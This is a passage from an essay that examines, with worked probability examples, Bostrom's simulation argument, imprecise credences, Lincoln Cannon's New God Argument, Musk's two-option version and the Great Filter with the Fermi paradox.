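New evidence can shift credence among the three possibilities, and Bostrom's FAQ gives two examples. If we discovered that nearly every advanced civilization meets a hazard it cannot avoid, extinction would become more likely and the other two possibilities less likely. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, extinction would become less likely and the other two more likely.

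In the second example, suppose that each disjunct starts with a credence of one third, and that the evidence of safe progress is one tenth as likely under extinction as under abstention or simulation. Multiplying each prior by the relative likelihood of the evidence gives weights in the ratio 1 : 10 : 10. The new credences are 1/21 for extinction and 10/21 each for abstention and simulation, or about 5%, 48% and 48%. The good news about survival has raised the credence in simulation from about 33% to about 48%.

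The evidence is equally likely under abstention and simulation, so the odds between them have not changed. Evidence of this kind cannot correct a poor initial split between the two, as the same update from other starting points shows. Each cell lists the credences in extinction, abstention and simulation, in that order.

| Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33%, 33%, 33% | 5%, 48%, 48% |
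| Kipping's even prior | 25%, 25%, 50% | 3%, 32%, 65% |
| Even odds at each step | 50%, 25%, 25% | 9%, 45%, 45% |

The factor of ten would require striking evidence. A civilization that will eventually die out may make safe progress for centuries first, so a few good decades are almost as likely under extinction as under the other disjuncts. The evidence may not be equally likely under abstention and simulation either. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that simulating a posthuman civilization might take so many resources that the simulators would end the simulation just before that stage. If this makes a safe approach to maturity half as likely under simulation as under abstention, equal starting credences of one third become 6% for extinction, 63% for abstention and 31% for simulation, so evidence of safe progress slightly lowers the credence in simulation.

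The calculation also treats the disjuncts as exclusive, as Kipping does explicitly, but the argument shows only that at least one is true. Very few civilizations might become posthuman, and very few of those might be interested in simulations. To allow for this overlap, we can divide the possibilities into four exclusive cases: extinction alone, abstention alone, both together, and simulation. If each starts at 25%, extinction and abstention each have a total credence of 50%, and simulation has 25%. If we then find evidence that is ten times less likely in the two cases involving extinction than in the other two, the totals become about 9% for extinction, 50% for abstention and 45% for simulation. These add up to more than 100% because the case with both extinction and abstention is counted twice. Simulation could also overlap with the other two, since nearly everyone might be simulated even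 if few civilizations survive, so a full treatment would need more cases.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Bostrom's reluctance to name a number raises the question of whether a rational person needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident one should be that the Earth's mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, and, if the answer is 0.75, why it shouldn't be 0.75001. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued as early as 1921 that we cannot always give a probability a numerical value.

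Supporters of imprecise credences represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines a version in which the set includes every function compatible with the person's evidence. The person's credence in a particular claim is then a range. Chalmers's "at least 25%" already describes a range, since it gives a lower limit but no upper one.

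Someone who uses imprecise probabilities does not have to choose one list of possibilities. If they find the lists of two, three and seven equally reasonable, they can say that their credence in simulation ranges from 14% to 50%. The philosopher Bradley argues that some imprecise probabilities do better than ordinary ones on coherence, invariance and how well they allow people to learn.

A person with such a set responds to evidence by updating every function in it. Suppose the credence in extinction ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and simulation gets from a tenth to nine tenths of the remainder. The credence in simulation then ranges from 0.02 to 0.81. After the person updates on the evidence of safe progress, with its factor of ten, extinction ranges from 0.01 to 0.29 and simulation from 0.07 to 0.89. The person can now say that extinction is less likely than not, because every function in the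 set puts it below one half. But some functions still make simulation more likely than abstention and others make it less likely, which a single figure of 48% would not show.

The main objection is that a person who starts with too wide a range can never learn, a problem known as belief inertia. Suppose someone is so ignorant about extinction that their credences include every value between 0 and 1. The evidence of safe progress lowers each value, taking 0.9 to 0.47, 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.999 to 0.99. But the range still runs from 0 to 1 after the update, because there are always values closer to 1. More evidence of the same kind would not narrow it. Vallinder argues that the problem is more widespread than previously recognized, while Bradley argues that it need not trouble supporters of imprecise credences.

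A person can avoid inertia by leaving out the most extreme values, as the range from 0.1 to 0.8 does. They then have to explain why the range ends at 0.8 and not 0.81, which is the encyclopedia's question again. It matters less here because moving an endpoint slightly rarely changes what all the functions agree on. But if the evidence cannot exclude the extreme values, leaving them out goes beyond the evidence, and the reason for using a range was to respect the evidence.

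A range can also widen when someone learns something, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a person's credence in being simulated runs from 0.14 to 0.5, and a fair coin has landed out of sight. A perfectly reliable informant says that the coin landed heads if and only if we are simulated. The person's credence in heads, which was exactly 0.5, now runs from 0.14 to 0.5. If the informant had said the opposite, it would run from 0.5 to 0.86. Either statement replaces an exact credence in heads with a range.

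In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider whether a different updating rule, or a restriction on which sets are reasonable, could prevent dilation. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is a weaker reason than inertia for returning to single numbers.

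## The New God Argument and other uses of the same form

If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it created our world. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, develops this idea into an argument for faith in God. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to become far more capable. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) argues that anyone who trusts in that future should also trust in something that may qualify as God. He does not claim to prove that God exists.

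This God would be part of nature. Cannon (2008), in *The New God Argument Begins*, gives a transcript of the first presentation, in which he and two colleagues set aside all-powerful beings who create out of nothing and defended "emergent Gods that organize worlds according to existing laws". They wanted to show secular atheists what their own expectations implied. Bostrom likewise describes simulators as natural beings who may be finite. He thinks the simulation hypothesis neither implies nor excludes the God of traditional theism, though he mentions a lifelong atheist who became an agnostic immediately after hearing the simulation argument.

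### Version 4.0 and its history

Cannon begins with what he calls the courage assumption, that humanity probably will not go extinct before it becomes a superhuman civilization. Cannon (2016), in *New God Argument (Version 3.3)*, defines superhumanity as descendants of humanity who are more intelligent than their ancestors in every way. He combines the courage assumption with two arguments. The compassion argument runs:

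1. Either humanity probably will go extinct first, or our superhuman civilization probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
2. Our superhuman civilization probably will decentralize power.
3. Therefore, given the courage assumption, superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

The creation argument has the same structure:

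1. Either humanity probably will go extinct first, or our superhuman civilization probably will not create many worlds that emulate its evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
2. Our superhuman civilization probably will create many such worlds.
3. Therefore, given the courage assumption, a superhuman civilization probably created our world.

The "God conclusion" simply joins the two results.

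The argument originally had six parts, including an "angel argument" that advanced civilizations probably exist already and three "charity arguments" for their benevolence. *New God Argument Version 2.0* (Cannon, 2010) kept only one of the charity arguments. *New God Argument Version 3.0* (Cannon, 2014) dropped the angel argument because the creation argument made its conclusion redundant. *The New God Argument Evolves* (Cannon, 2019) attributes the version numbers to Cannon's work as a software engineer.

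The extinction premise has changed twice. In 2008 the presenters assumed that humanity "probably will not" go extinct first, wording they chose to balance trust in good futures with attention to the risks. Cannon removed "probably" in 2010 and restored it only in Version 4.0, where his introductory explanation still has "will not". He writes that the latest changes in wording do not alter the intended meaning. But a reader can accept "probably will not" with a credence just above 0.5, whereas "will not" requires a credence close to 1.

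### How likely "probably" has to be

*Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (Marek Wójtowicz, 2025) examines the logic of a version of the New God Argument that Cannon published in 2022. Wójtowicz agrees that if two parts of a true three-part disjunction are false, the third must be true, but he questions whether Cannon's assumptions make the other two parts false.

Cannon assumes that superhumanity probably will create many worlds in order to exclude the alternative, "superhumanity probably will not create many worlds". This works only if a claim and its denial cannot both be probable. Wójtowicz cites a survey in which most people took "probably" to mean 75% to 80%, although answers ranged from 45% to 85%. If 45% is enough, someone who gives each side 50% can call both probable, and Cannon's assumption does not exclude the alternative. The inference therefore needs the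 further assumption that "probably" means more than 50%. The extinction premise did not depend on this assumption in the 2022 version, which said that humanity "will not" go extinct, but it does in Version 4.0.

Cannon (2025) replies in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* that the point about 50% is true and important but "not problematic", and compares his use of "probably" with Bostrom's. He adds that the argument works whether or not the disjuncts exclude each other. Both points are right as far as validity is concerned. A stricter standard would also keep the argument valid, because a claim and its denial cannot both be above 75%. But whatever standard Cannon chooses also applies inside the disjunctions, and makes them much harder to accept.

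### "Probably" inside a disjunction

Suppose exactly one of three things must happen: humanity goes extinct first (A, with probability 0.4), a superhuman civilization centralizes power (B, 0.3), or superhuman civilizations become more compassionate than we are (C, 0.3). It is certain that one of them will happen, but none is probable, because none has a probability above 0.5. So "A or B or C" is true, while "probably A, or probably B, or probably C" is false.

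Cannon's disjunctive premises have the second form. A reader with these probabilities would agree that humanity probably won't go extinct first (0.6) and that centralization probably won't happen (0.7), but should give compassion only 0.3. The argument is valid, but its disjunctive premise is false for this reader even though the list of possibilities is complete. To support the premise, Cannon would have to show that compassion is more than 50% likely whenever neither of the other outcomes is more than 50% likely. Raising the standard to 75% would make this harder, since one of the three outcomes would then need a probability above 75%.

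The calculation changes slightly if the second probability is conditional on humanity becoming superhuman, as Cannon's wording suggests. In the creation argument, a reader might have a credence of 0.4 that nearly all civilizations go extinct first, 0.25 that nearly all survivors abstain from creating worlds, and 0.35 that nearly all worlds like ours have creators. If humanity is typical, its probability of surviving is 0.6, and its probability of creating many worlds if it survives is 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. This reader accepts both of Cannon's assumptions about the future but gives only 0.35 to the conclusion that a superhuman civilization created our world.

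The 0.35 figure is the product of the two steps' probabilities. If each step is barely more likely than not, the product is barely above a quarter. For the product to exceed one half, two equally likely steps must each have a probability above about 0.71. Someone who divides their credence evenly among Bostrom's three disjuncts, as he suggested in 2003, can therefore accept the simulation argument but not Cannon's version of it.

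Cannon could answer that "probably" describes how often things happen across civilizations, not how confident a reader is. If 60% of civilizations survive and 60% of those create a thousand worlds each, there are 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360 created histories for every original one, so 99.7% of histories are created. On this reading the creation disjunction is very plausible, because the large number of worlds makes up for the two moderate fractions. But the reader then has to be confident about the fractions. Someone may have a credence of 0.6 in humanity's survival because they don't know whether nearly all civilizations survive or nearly none do, and that person cannot assert that 60% survive.

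A simpler repair is to remove "probably" from the disjunctions and assign a credence to each premise as a whole. Cannon then has five premises, counting survival once although both arguments use it: that humanity survives, that it decentralizes power, that it creates many worlds, and the two disjunctions. If each has a credence of 0.9, then by the Suppes-Adams theorem the probability that both conclusions are true is at least 0.5. If each has a credence of 0.8, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

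### From two conclusions to a compassionate creator

The God conclusion applies "probably" to each of its halves separately. Suppose there are ten equally likely cases. Superhuman civilizations are more compassionate than we are in cases one to six, and a superhuman civilization created our world in cases five to ten. Each claim then has a probability of 0.6, but both are true only in cases five and six, so the probability that both are true is 0.2.

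That is the lowest possible figure. The probability that both claims are true is 0.36 if they are independent, and it cannot be higher than 0.6. The God conclusion can therefore be true as Cannon words it even if it is quite unlikely both that superhuman civilizations are compassionate and that one of them created our world. Two equally probable claims are guaranteed to be more likely than not to be true together only if each has a probability above 0.75.

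The two claims may also conflict. Bostrom suggested that advanced civilizations might not run ancestor-simulations because of the suffering inside them, and this reason should carry more weight with more compassionate civilizations. Cannon (2019), in *New God Argument Version 3.4*, writes that the only ethical explanations he can see for intentionally creating a world like ours depend on genuine creativity that comes from genuine risk. He says he would become an atheist again if he became convinced that a universal optimum was possible. His explanation might account for why a compassionate civilization would create a world with some suffering in it, but it does not show that such civilizations create worlds as often as others do.

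Even if both claims are true, our own creator might be an exception. Suppose six of ten superhuman civilizations are compassionate and create ten worlds each, while the other four create a thousand each. Most of the civilizations are compassionate, but only 60 of the 4,060 created worlds, about 1.5%, have a compassionate creator.

The 2008 version had a separate argument for this step. Civilizations that create many worlds would realize that they probably live in a created world, so they would treat their creations as they hoped their own creators would treat them. The presenters also suggested that creators might love their creations as parents love their children. Cannon now regards this argument as a weaker special case of the general claim about power and compassion. But the general claim isn't specifically about creators, so Version 4.0 gives less support for a compassionate creator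 than the 2008 version did.

### Counting worlds and predicting compassion

Wójtowicz observes that once Cannon assumes humanity's survival, each argument reduces to a single inference. The first goes from the creation of many worlds to the claim that our world has a creator, and the second from decentralized power to compassion. Wójtowicz finds neither inference convincing and describes the first as closer to science fiction than to scientific method.

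That is too dismissive of the first inference, which uses the same reasoning as the simulation argument. If created histories vastly outnumber original ones, and we can't tell from observation which kind ours is, we have reason to think ours is created. The inference has the weaknesses already described for Bostrom's argument, but it rests on reasoning that we can examine.

Cannon extends the reasoning beyond computers to any way of creating worlds. Critics who doubt that simulations can be conscious then have to consider other methods, such as building physical worlds. But the number of created worlds depends on the method. Bostrom's enormous figures come from estimates of computing power, so they don't apply to worlds that each require a planet's worth of matter.

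Wójtowicz makes a stronger objection when he says that the reasons for expecting superhumans to create many worlds are tentative. Cannon's reasons are mostly about motives. He expects superhumans to emulate their history for the same reasons people now pursue cosmology, archaeology and family history. He also thinks that understanding the past and producing more creators would help almost any intelligent being achieve its goals.

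The inference from decentralization to compassion has no similar calculation behind it. Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, presents the reasoning in three steps:

1. An agent's intelligence generally does not allow us to predict its final goals.
2. Every agent needs resources to achieve its goals. If it can get them only by cooperating, its behavior becomes more predictable and it is easier to trust.
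3. Spreading power widely makes cooperation necessary, so it reduces the danger from unpredictable superintelligences.

In explaining Version 3.4, Cannon adds that increasing cooperation becomes "practically indistinguishable from compassion" at its limit. He defines compassion as the capacity to help others achieve their goals, or at least not to thwart them. This answers part of the criticism from Wójtowicz, who uses a dictionary definition of compassion as sympathy for others' suffering and asks how it could apply to superhumans who may never suffer.

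The three steps make cooperation plausible between agents of roughly equal power, but a creator and its creations are extremely unequal. Cannon writes that it is hard or impossible to predict whether a considerably more powerful intelligence will cooperate or conquer. By his own reasoning, we cannot predict how a superhuman creator would treat us.

His disjunction also leaves out other ways for a civilization with decentralized power to survive. In 2008 the presenters named three ways an advanced civilization could have avoided destroying itself: its destructive capacity had not grown, its defenses had kept pace, or it had become more benevolent. They rejected the idea that defenses had kept pace, partly because armor covers only some of the body and nothing protects people from a nuclear explosion. They imagined a weapon that costs a few dollars and can destroy the planet, and argued that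 people as benevolent as we are would not survive it. Version 4.0 does not list better defenses. Yet if 40% of surviving decentralized civilizations survived through greater compassion, 30% through better defenses and 30% by settling many planets, a surviving one would probably not be more compassionate than we are.

Critics have also told Cannon that removing a central power can lead to tribalism and war. Cannon replies that tribalism fragments power without decentralizing it, because power can still be centralized within each fragment. This distinction is reasonable, but if every violent outcome counts as fragmentation, decentralization leads to cooperation by definition, and the assumption that we will decentralize power becomes much harder to accept. One piece of evidence that Wójtowicz quotes from Cannon's 2022 version is that violence has declined and civil liberties have improved as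 governments have become more powerful, which counts against the link between decentralization and cooperation.

The creation argument has kept almost the same wording since 2008, whereas Cannon lists nine earlier formulations of the compassion argument. He considers the latest stronger because it is more general. But a more general claim needs more evidence, and nobody has observed a superhuman civilization.

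### Descendants and creators

Wójtowicz also argues that the survival assumption, on which superhumanity evolves from humanity, contradicts the creation conclusion, on which superhumanity created humanity. Cannon replies that a person can be both a descendant and an ancestor, and that superhumanity can exist before and after us in different forms. Cannon is right, because the civilization that created us would be different from the one that descends from us. Wójtowicz's complaint that the first assumption takes God's existence for granted fails for the same reason, since that assumption is only about our descendants.

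Some of his other questions are harder to answer, such as whether a small gain in intelligence would make our descendants superhuman, and whether humanity would count as extinct if it evolved into something else. Cannon concedes that "superhumanity", "compassion" and "creation" need fuller definitions, and that he should explain the steps of both arguments better. In Version 4.0 he names the assumptions more clearly but does not define these terms.

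The lack of a clear boundary also makes it hard to see that the three disjuncts omit a possibility, which is that humanity survives indefinitely without becoming superhuman. In the explanation of Version 3.3, Cannon wrote that without more compassion humanity would probably "stagnate or destroy itself". Of these two outcomes, only extinction appears in the formal disjunctions of Versions 3.3 and 4.0.

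### Practical reasons for believing in survival

Cannon offers little evidence that humanity will survive, and he grants that this assumption could be wrong. But he thinks that unless we know it is wrong, there can be practical or moral grounds for trusting in it and working to make it true. In 2008 he compared this to discovering an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth in five years. He thought most people would start planning to deflect it, even while feeling anxious. He also gave the example of materials at a dock, which become a ship only if someone trusts that they can become one and does the work.

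These examples show that hope can be useful, but a plan can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. If a deflection mission raised humanity's chance of survival from zero to 0.2, people would have excellent reason to launch it and to work as if it would succeed. Their credence in survival should still be only 0.2, which is too low for the courage assumption. In Version 3.3, Cannon wrote of reasons "to behave as if it is true", which fits this case better than the current wording. By Version 3.4 he had changed this to reasons to "trust that it is true".

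Trust in humanity's survival can sometimes become accurate through its effect on what people do. If confidence in survival led enough people to work toward it, and their work raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the effect of that work would justify a credence of 0.6. This is possible because the future partly depends on what people do. Whether a superhuman civilization created our world does not depend on what we do, so no amount of effort can make the creation conclusion true.

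A practical reason to act on a claim also isn't evidence for what the claim implies. A hiker who can escape a forest fire only by crossing an old bridge has good reason to act as if the bridge will hold. She may know that it will hold only if someone repaired it last year, but her need to escape isn't evidence that anyone did. Similarly, a moral duty to work for humanity's survival isn't evidence about who created our world.

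Cannon defines trust as the belief that something is reliable or effective for achieving goals, so he might reply that his conclusion is practical too. He would then need a separate argument that trusting in a creator helps us achieve our goals, because the usefulness of trusting in survival does not show this. A person could work just as hard to prevent extinction while having no opinion about how the world began.

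The argument is more effective against people who already expect humanity to survive, as the secular audience of 2008 was expected to. Suppose a transhumanist thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of creating many worlds. If they also fully accept the counting argument and think humanity is typical, they should be at least 81% confident that our world was created, so they can't consistently dismiss the idea as absurd.

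This does not show that atheists must distrust humanity's potential, though Cannon suggests they may. An atheist can expect humanity to flourish but doubt that superhumans will create many worlds. Or they can accept that we probably have a creator without calling that creator God.

### Terraformed planets and created universes

The presenters in 2008 argued that the simulation argument works equally well for other ways of creating worlds, such as terraforming (making a planet suitable for life) and creating whole universes, which they called cosmoforming. They added that people should discard any version that contradicts the evidence. In his FAQ, Bostrom agrees that the form can be reused, but he first asks whether the empirical conditions are met and whether the result would be interesting.

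His terraformation argument has three disjuncts. Either almost all civilizations at our stage fail to become capable of terraforming, or almost all capable ones decide against it, or we almost certainly live on a planet that an advanced civilization terraformed and seeded with life. The first disjunct covers more than extinction, since a civilization could survive for a long time without acquiring the technology. To make the argument precisely analogous to the simulation argument, he lists several conditions:

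- civilizations cannot directly detect whether their home planet was terraformed;
- each civilization that takes up terraforming terraforms a large number of planets;
- creatures similar to us evolve on those planets;
- enough civilizations arose early enough to terraform many planets before our time.

The last condition is the most distinctive. The inhabitants of a terraformed planet can work out the age of the universe, whereas people in a simulation cannot tell how late in the history of the outside world they live. The universe is almost 14 billion years old and the Earth about 4.5 billion, so anyone who prepared the Earth for life when it was new must have belonged to a civilization that arose within the universe's first nine billion years or so.

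Suppose that 99.9% of all civilizations that ever exist will arise on terraformed planets, but that the figure for civilizations arising by our time is only 0.1%. We know roughly when we live, so we should use the second figure and be 99.9% confident that our planet was not terraformed, even if later civilizations survive and terraform many planets.

The cosmoformation argument avoids this difficulty. It supposes that advanced civilizations use an unknown technology to produce "baby universes", perhaps by engineering singularities that expand into hidden dimensions. The inhabitants could measure the age of their own universe, but they could not infer from it how many universes had come before. Bostrom considers the argument easy to construct but doubts that we would learn much from it, because it would not be very surprising if even the most advanced civilizations could not create universes.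 He also thinks that learning our universe had intelligent creators might be less shocking than learning we live in a computer simulation.

The versions are compatible, so our world could be both simulated and, within the simulation, terraformed. But evidence for one version does not support another. Even if a computer could run a trillion simulations, that would not be evidence that anyone can create a universe.

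### Elon Musk's two options

Elon Musk made a shorter version of the argument famous in 2016. According to Snopes (2017), he expected games to run on billions of computers and set-top boxes, and put the odds that we are in base reality at one in billions. He added that either we will create simulations indistinguishable from reality or civilization will cease to exist, and that "those are the two options".

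This disjunction leaves out the possibility that advanced civilizations choose not to simulate minds. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, who quote Musk's remark, suggest that they might abstain because of a lack of interest, a taboo or an ethical objection to deceiving conscious beings. They also point out that even occasional violations of a taboo could produce a significant number of simulated people. Abstention would have to be very thorough, as in Bostrom's argument, which is a reason to give it a low probability but not to omit it.

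Omitting the abstention option can change the result considerably. Suppose a reader gives extinction 0.3, abstention 0.4 and simulation 0.3, and treats them as exclusive. Given survival, this reader's probability of simulation is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Someone who accepts only Musk's two options must conclude that simulation is certain given survival.

Musk repeated the argument on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018. *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* (2018) quotes him as saying that, given any rate of improvement, either games will become indistinguishable from reality or civilization will end. He concluded that we are most likely in a simulation "because we exist". Our existence shows that our civilization has not ended yet, but it could still end before it can build such games, so our existence cannot exclude the extinction disjunct.

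He also relied on the age of the universe, which has given other civilizations plenty of time to develop such technology. That improves the argument because it no longer depends on our own future, but those civilizations could also have died out or chosen not to develop or use the technology. A game can also be indistinguishable from reality for players who enter it from outside, even if it contains no conscious simulated people. Only simulated people, in large enough numbers, would give us reason to think that we are simulated.

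In 2016 Musk said that we should perhaps hope to be in a simulation, because the alternative might be a calamity that erases civilization. Motherboard published a response that disputed this and noted that he had overlooked the possibility that advanced civilizations survive and choose not to run simulations, in which case we can live in base reality and still have a long future.

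## The Great Filter: either life like ours is rare or its future is short

Musk argued that other civilizations have had plenty of time to build simulations because the universe is so old. They have also had plenty of time to reach Earth, but we see no sign that any has. Bostrom (2008) estimates in *Where Are They?* that self-replicating probes traveling at 1% of the speed of light could settle our galaxy in about twenty million years, and some planets are billions of years older than ours. The conflict between the huge number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

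Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, drew a conclusion about humanity's future from this silence. He listed the main steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space:

1. the right star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
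9. a colonization explosion

The last step is an expansion too large for any single disaster to stop. Hanson expects that at least a few members of most surviving civilizations would try to expand, because life on Earth has filled every niche it could. He also expects colonists to change the stars and planets they use in ways we would notice. But none of the roughly 10²¹ stars in the part of the universe that could have affected us seems to have produced such an expansion. So at least one step must be very improbable. Hanson calls the whole barrier the Great Filter.

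Either the improbable step lies behind us, in which case civilizations at our stage are extremely rare, or it lies ahead, in which case almost none of them goes on to spread. Let p_past be the probability that a star produces a civilization at our stage, and p_future the probability that such a civilization later spreads visibly. The silence then implies that

10²¹ × p_past × p_future is not much more than 1

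If one star in a billion produces a civilization like ours, about a trillion such civilizations have existed, and p_future can be no more than about one in a trillion. So the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are. Unlike the doomsday argument, this argument relies on astronomical observations.

Even if life like ours rarely arises, its future may not be safe. If p_past is 10⁻²¹, the silence is consistent with any value of p_future. Hanson's illustration has eleven steps, each with about a 1% chance of success, for a combined chance of 10⁻²². Ten of the steps are behind us, but the last is avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization, so in this illustration humanity has about a 1% chance of spreading.

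A catastrophe could explain the silence by itself only if it stopped nearly every civilization. Bostrom doubts that asteroids or supervolcanoes could do this, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse that delayed expansion by a thousand years would not explain the silence either. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that almost every advanced civilization discovers and almost none survives. His list of dangers includes superintelligence with destructive goals, but a superintelligence that killed its makers and then colonized space would be as visible as they would have been. Conversely, a civilization could build a friendly superintelligence and still fail before it spread. The filter ahead is therefore not the same as extinction before superintelligence.

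### What life on Mars would mean

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one solar system, it would presumably have arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the filter. The improbable step would have to come later, and might still be ahead of us. More complex Martian life would be worse news, because it would rule out more of the steps behind us as the filter.

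A small example shows how much worse. Suppose a reader thinks that nearly all of the filter lies in one of four places, with the credences in the "Before" column below. If the filter is the origin of life, the reader gives a 0.1% chance that probes will find traces of independent microbes on Mars. If the filter comes later, the chance is 10%. After such a discovery, the credence that the filter lies ahead is

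(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Suppose that finding animal fossils is a hundred times less likely if the filter is in either of the first two places than if it is in either of the others.

| Location of the filter | Before | Microbes found | Animal fossils found | No life found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first simple life | 40% | 1% | 1% | 43% |
| From simple life to animals | 30% | 50% | 1% | 29% |
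| From animals to our stage | 10% | 17% | 33% | 10% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 33% | 65% | 19% |

Bostrom is right about the direction of each change. But a sterile Mars is only slightly good news for this reader, who already expected it. Finding microbes there would leave the relative odds of the last three places unchanged, so it should worry someone who thinks complex cells or animals are extremely hard to evolve less than someone who thinks those steps are easy.

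The argument requires life to have begun independently on each planet. As Hanson noted, if life began on one of the two planets and traveled to the other, finding it on both would tell us little about how easily life begins.

### Single best guesses and full distributions

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the lack of evidence for alien civilizations should not be surprising. They think the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses without accounting for how uncertain each one is.

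Their toy example has nine factors, whose product is the probability that a given star produces intelligent life. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best single guess for each is 0.1, so the product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

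An empty galaxy would be a mystery. Sandberg and colleagues had a computer repeatedly draw each of nine factors at random from its range and multiply the values. The galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time.

The two results differ so much because a few low factors can leave the galaxy empty. If two of the nine are 0.01 and the other seven are 0.1, the expected number of civilizations falls from 100 to 1, and the chance of none rises to about 37%. The average over all the random draws is still 100, but much of that comes from draws with high expected numbers, which can reach 51,200. In half the draws, the expected number is below about nine. An article from Lumina links the example to what Sam Savage calls the "flaw of averages", the mistake of replacing an uncertain quantity with a single typical value.

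Not every long product needs this treatment. The probability that one particular civilization will pass nine steps is the product of the average probabilities, provided that the uncertainties are independent. The width of the ranges then makes no difference. The width matters in the toy example because the same unknown factors apply to all 100 billion stars, so low values make them all fail together.

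Even for a single civilization, multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the uncertainties are linked. Suppose each of two factors is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But if the two factors are always both low or both high, the correct probability is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41. Anyone who multiplies a long list of guesses therefore has to say whether a mistake about one would make mistakes about the others more likely.

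### Which half of the filter the silence supports

For their full model, Sandberg and colleagues used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilization remains detectable. The mean estimate was 27 million civilizations, but the median was 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

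The silence raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars hardly change it. The 99.6% estimate comes from a model in which civilizations settle the galaxy and would already have reached us.

Sandberg and colleagues also asked which factors the silence should make us revise. Their median estimate for the fraction of suitable planets with life fell by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, depending on which observation they used, but their median for the lifetime of civilizations fell by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

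A simpler case shows why. Suppose a reader thinks civilizations at our stage are equally likely to arise around one star in a thousand or one in 10³⁰. Suppose the reader also thinks, independently, that the share of these civilizations that spread is equally likely to be half or one in a thousand. If one star in a thousand had a civilization like ours, 10²¹ stars would produce about 10¹⁵ expanding civilizations even at the lower rate of spreading. The silence therefore rules out civilizations like ours being that common, but leaves the two possibilities for their future equally likely.

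This is a good reply to anyone who infers doom directly from an empty sky. It makes the rarity of life more credible, which supports one side of the disjunction rather than refuting it. The reply also depends on how uncertain the past steps are. Sandberg and colleagues used their own judgment to set the standard deviation of the rate at which life begins at 50 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if it became radically unclear whether civilizations are detectable. If biologists showed that at least one star in a million produces a civilization like ours, p_future could be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵.

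### Hard steps in evolution

Research on how life reached our stage therefore affects how worried we should be about the next one. Much of it responds to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that human evolution was intrinsically unlikely. Humans appeared after much of the Earth's habitable period had passed. Carter thought this would be a strange coincidence if intelligent life usually evolved quickly. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, then in the rare cases where it does evolve, it will tend to appear late.

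A step is "hard" in this model if its expected time is long compared with the time available. Hanson illustrates the model with five locks that someone has to pick in order within an hour, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when all five open in time, the fourth and fifth locks each take 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times harder. About the same amount of time is left over. We would therefore expect hard steps to leave roughly equal gaps in the fossil record, but we cannot infer from the gaps how hard the steps were.

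*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are roughly evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts. Each seems to have happened only once, but that doesn't mean it was improbable. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving traces, or the first to succeed may have taken the available resources and kept later ones from succeeding.

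Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because the Earth's environment could not support them earlier. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and the Earth has had that reliably for only about the last 9% of its history. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing it by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology on other planets.

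Even if they are right, the filter need not lie ahead. The Earth's mass, composition or distance from the Sun could be unusual, and these are set only once for each planet. A filter of that kind would be behind us even if evolution on a suitable planet were easy.

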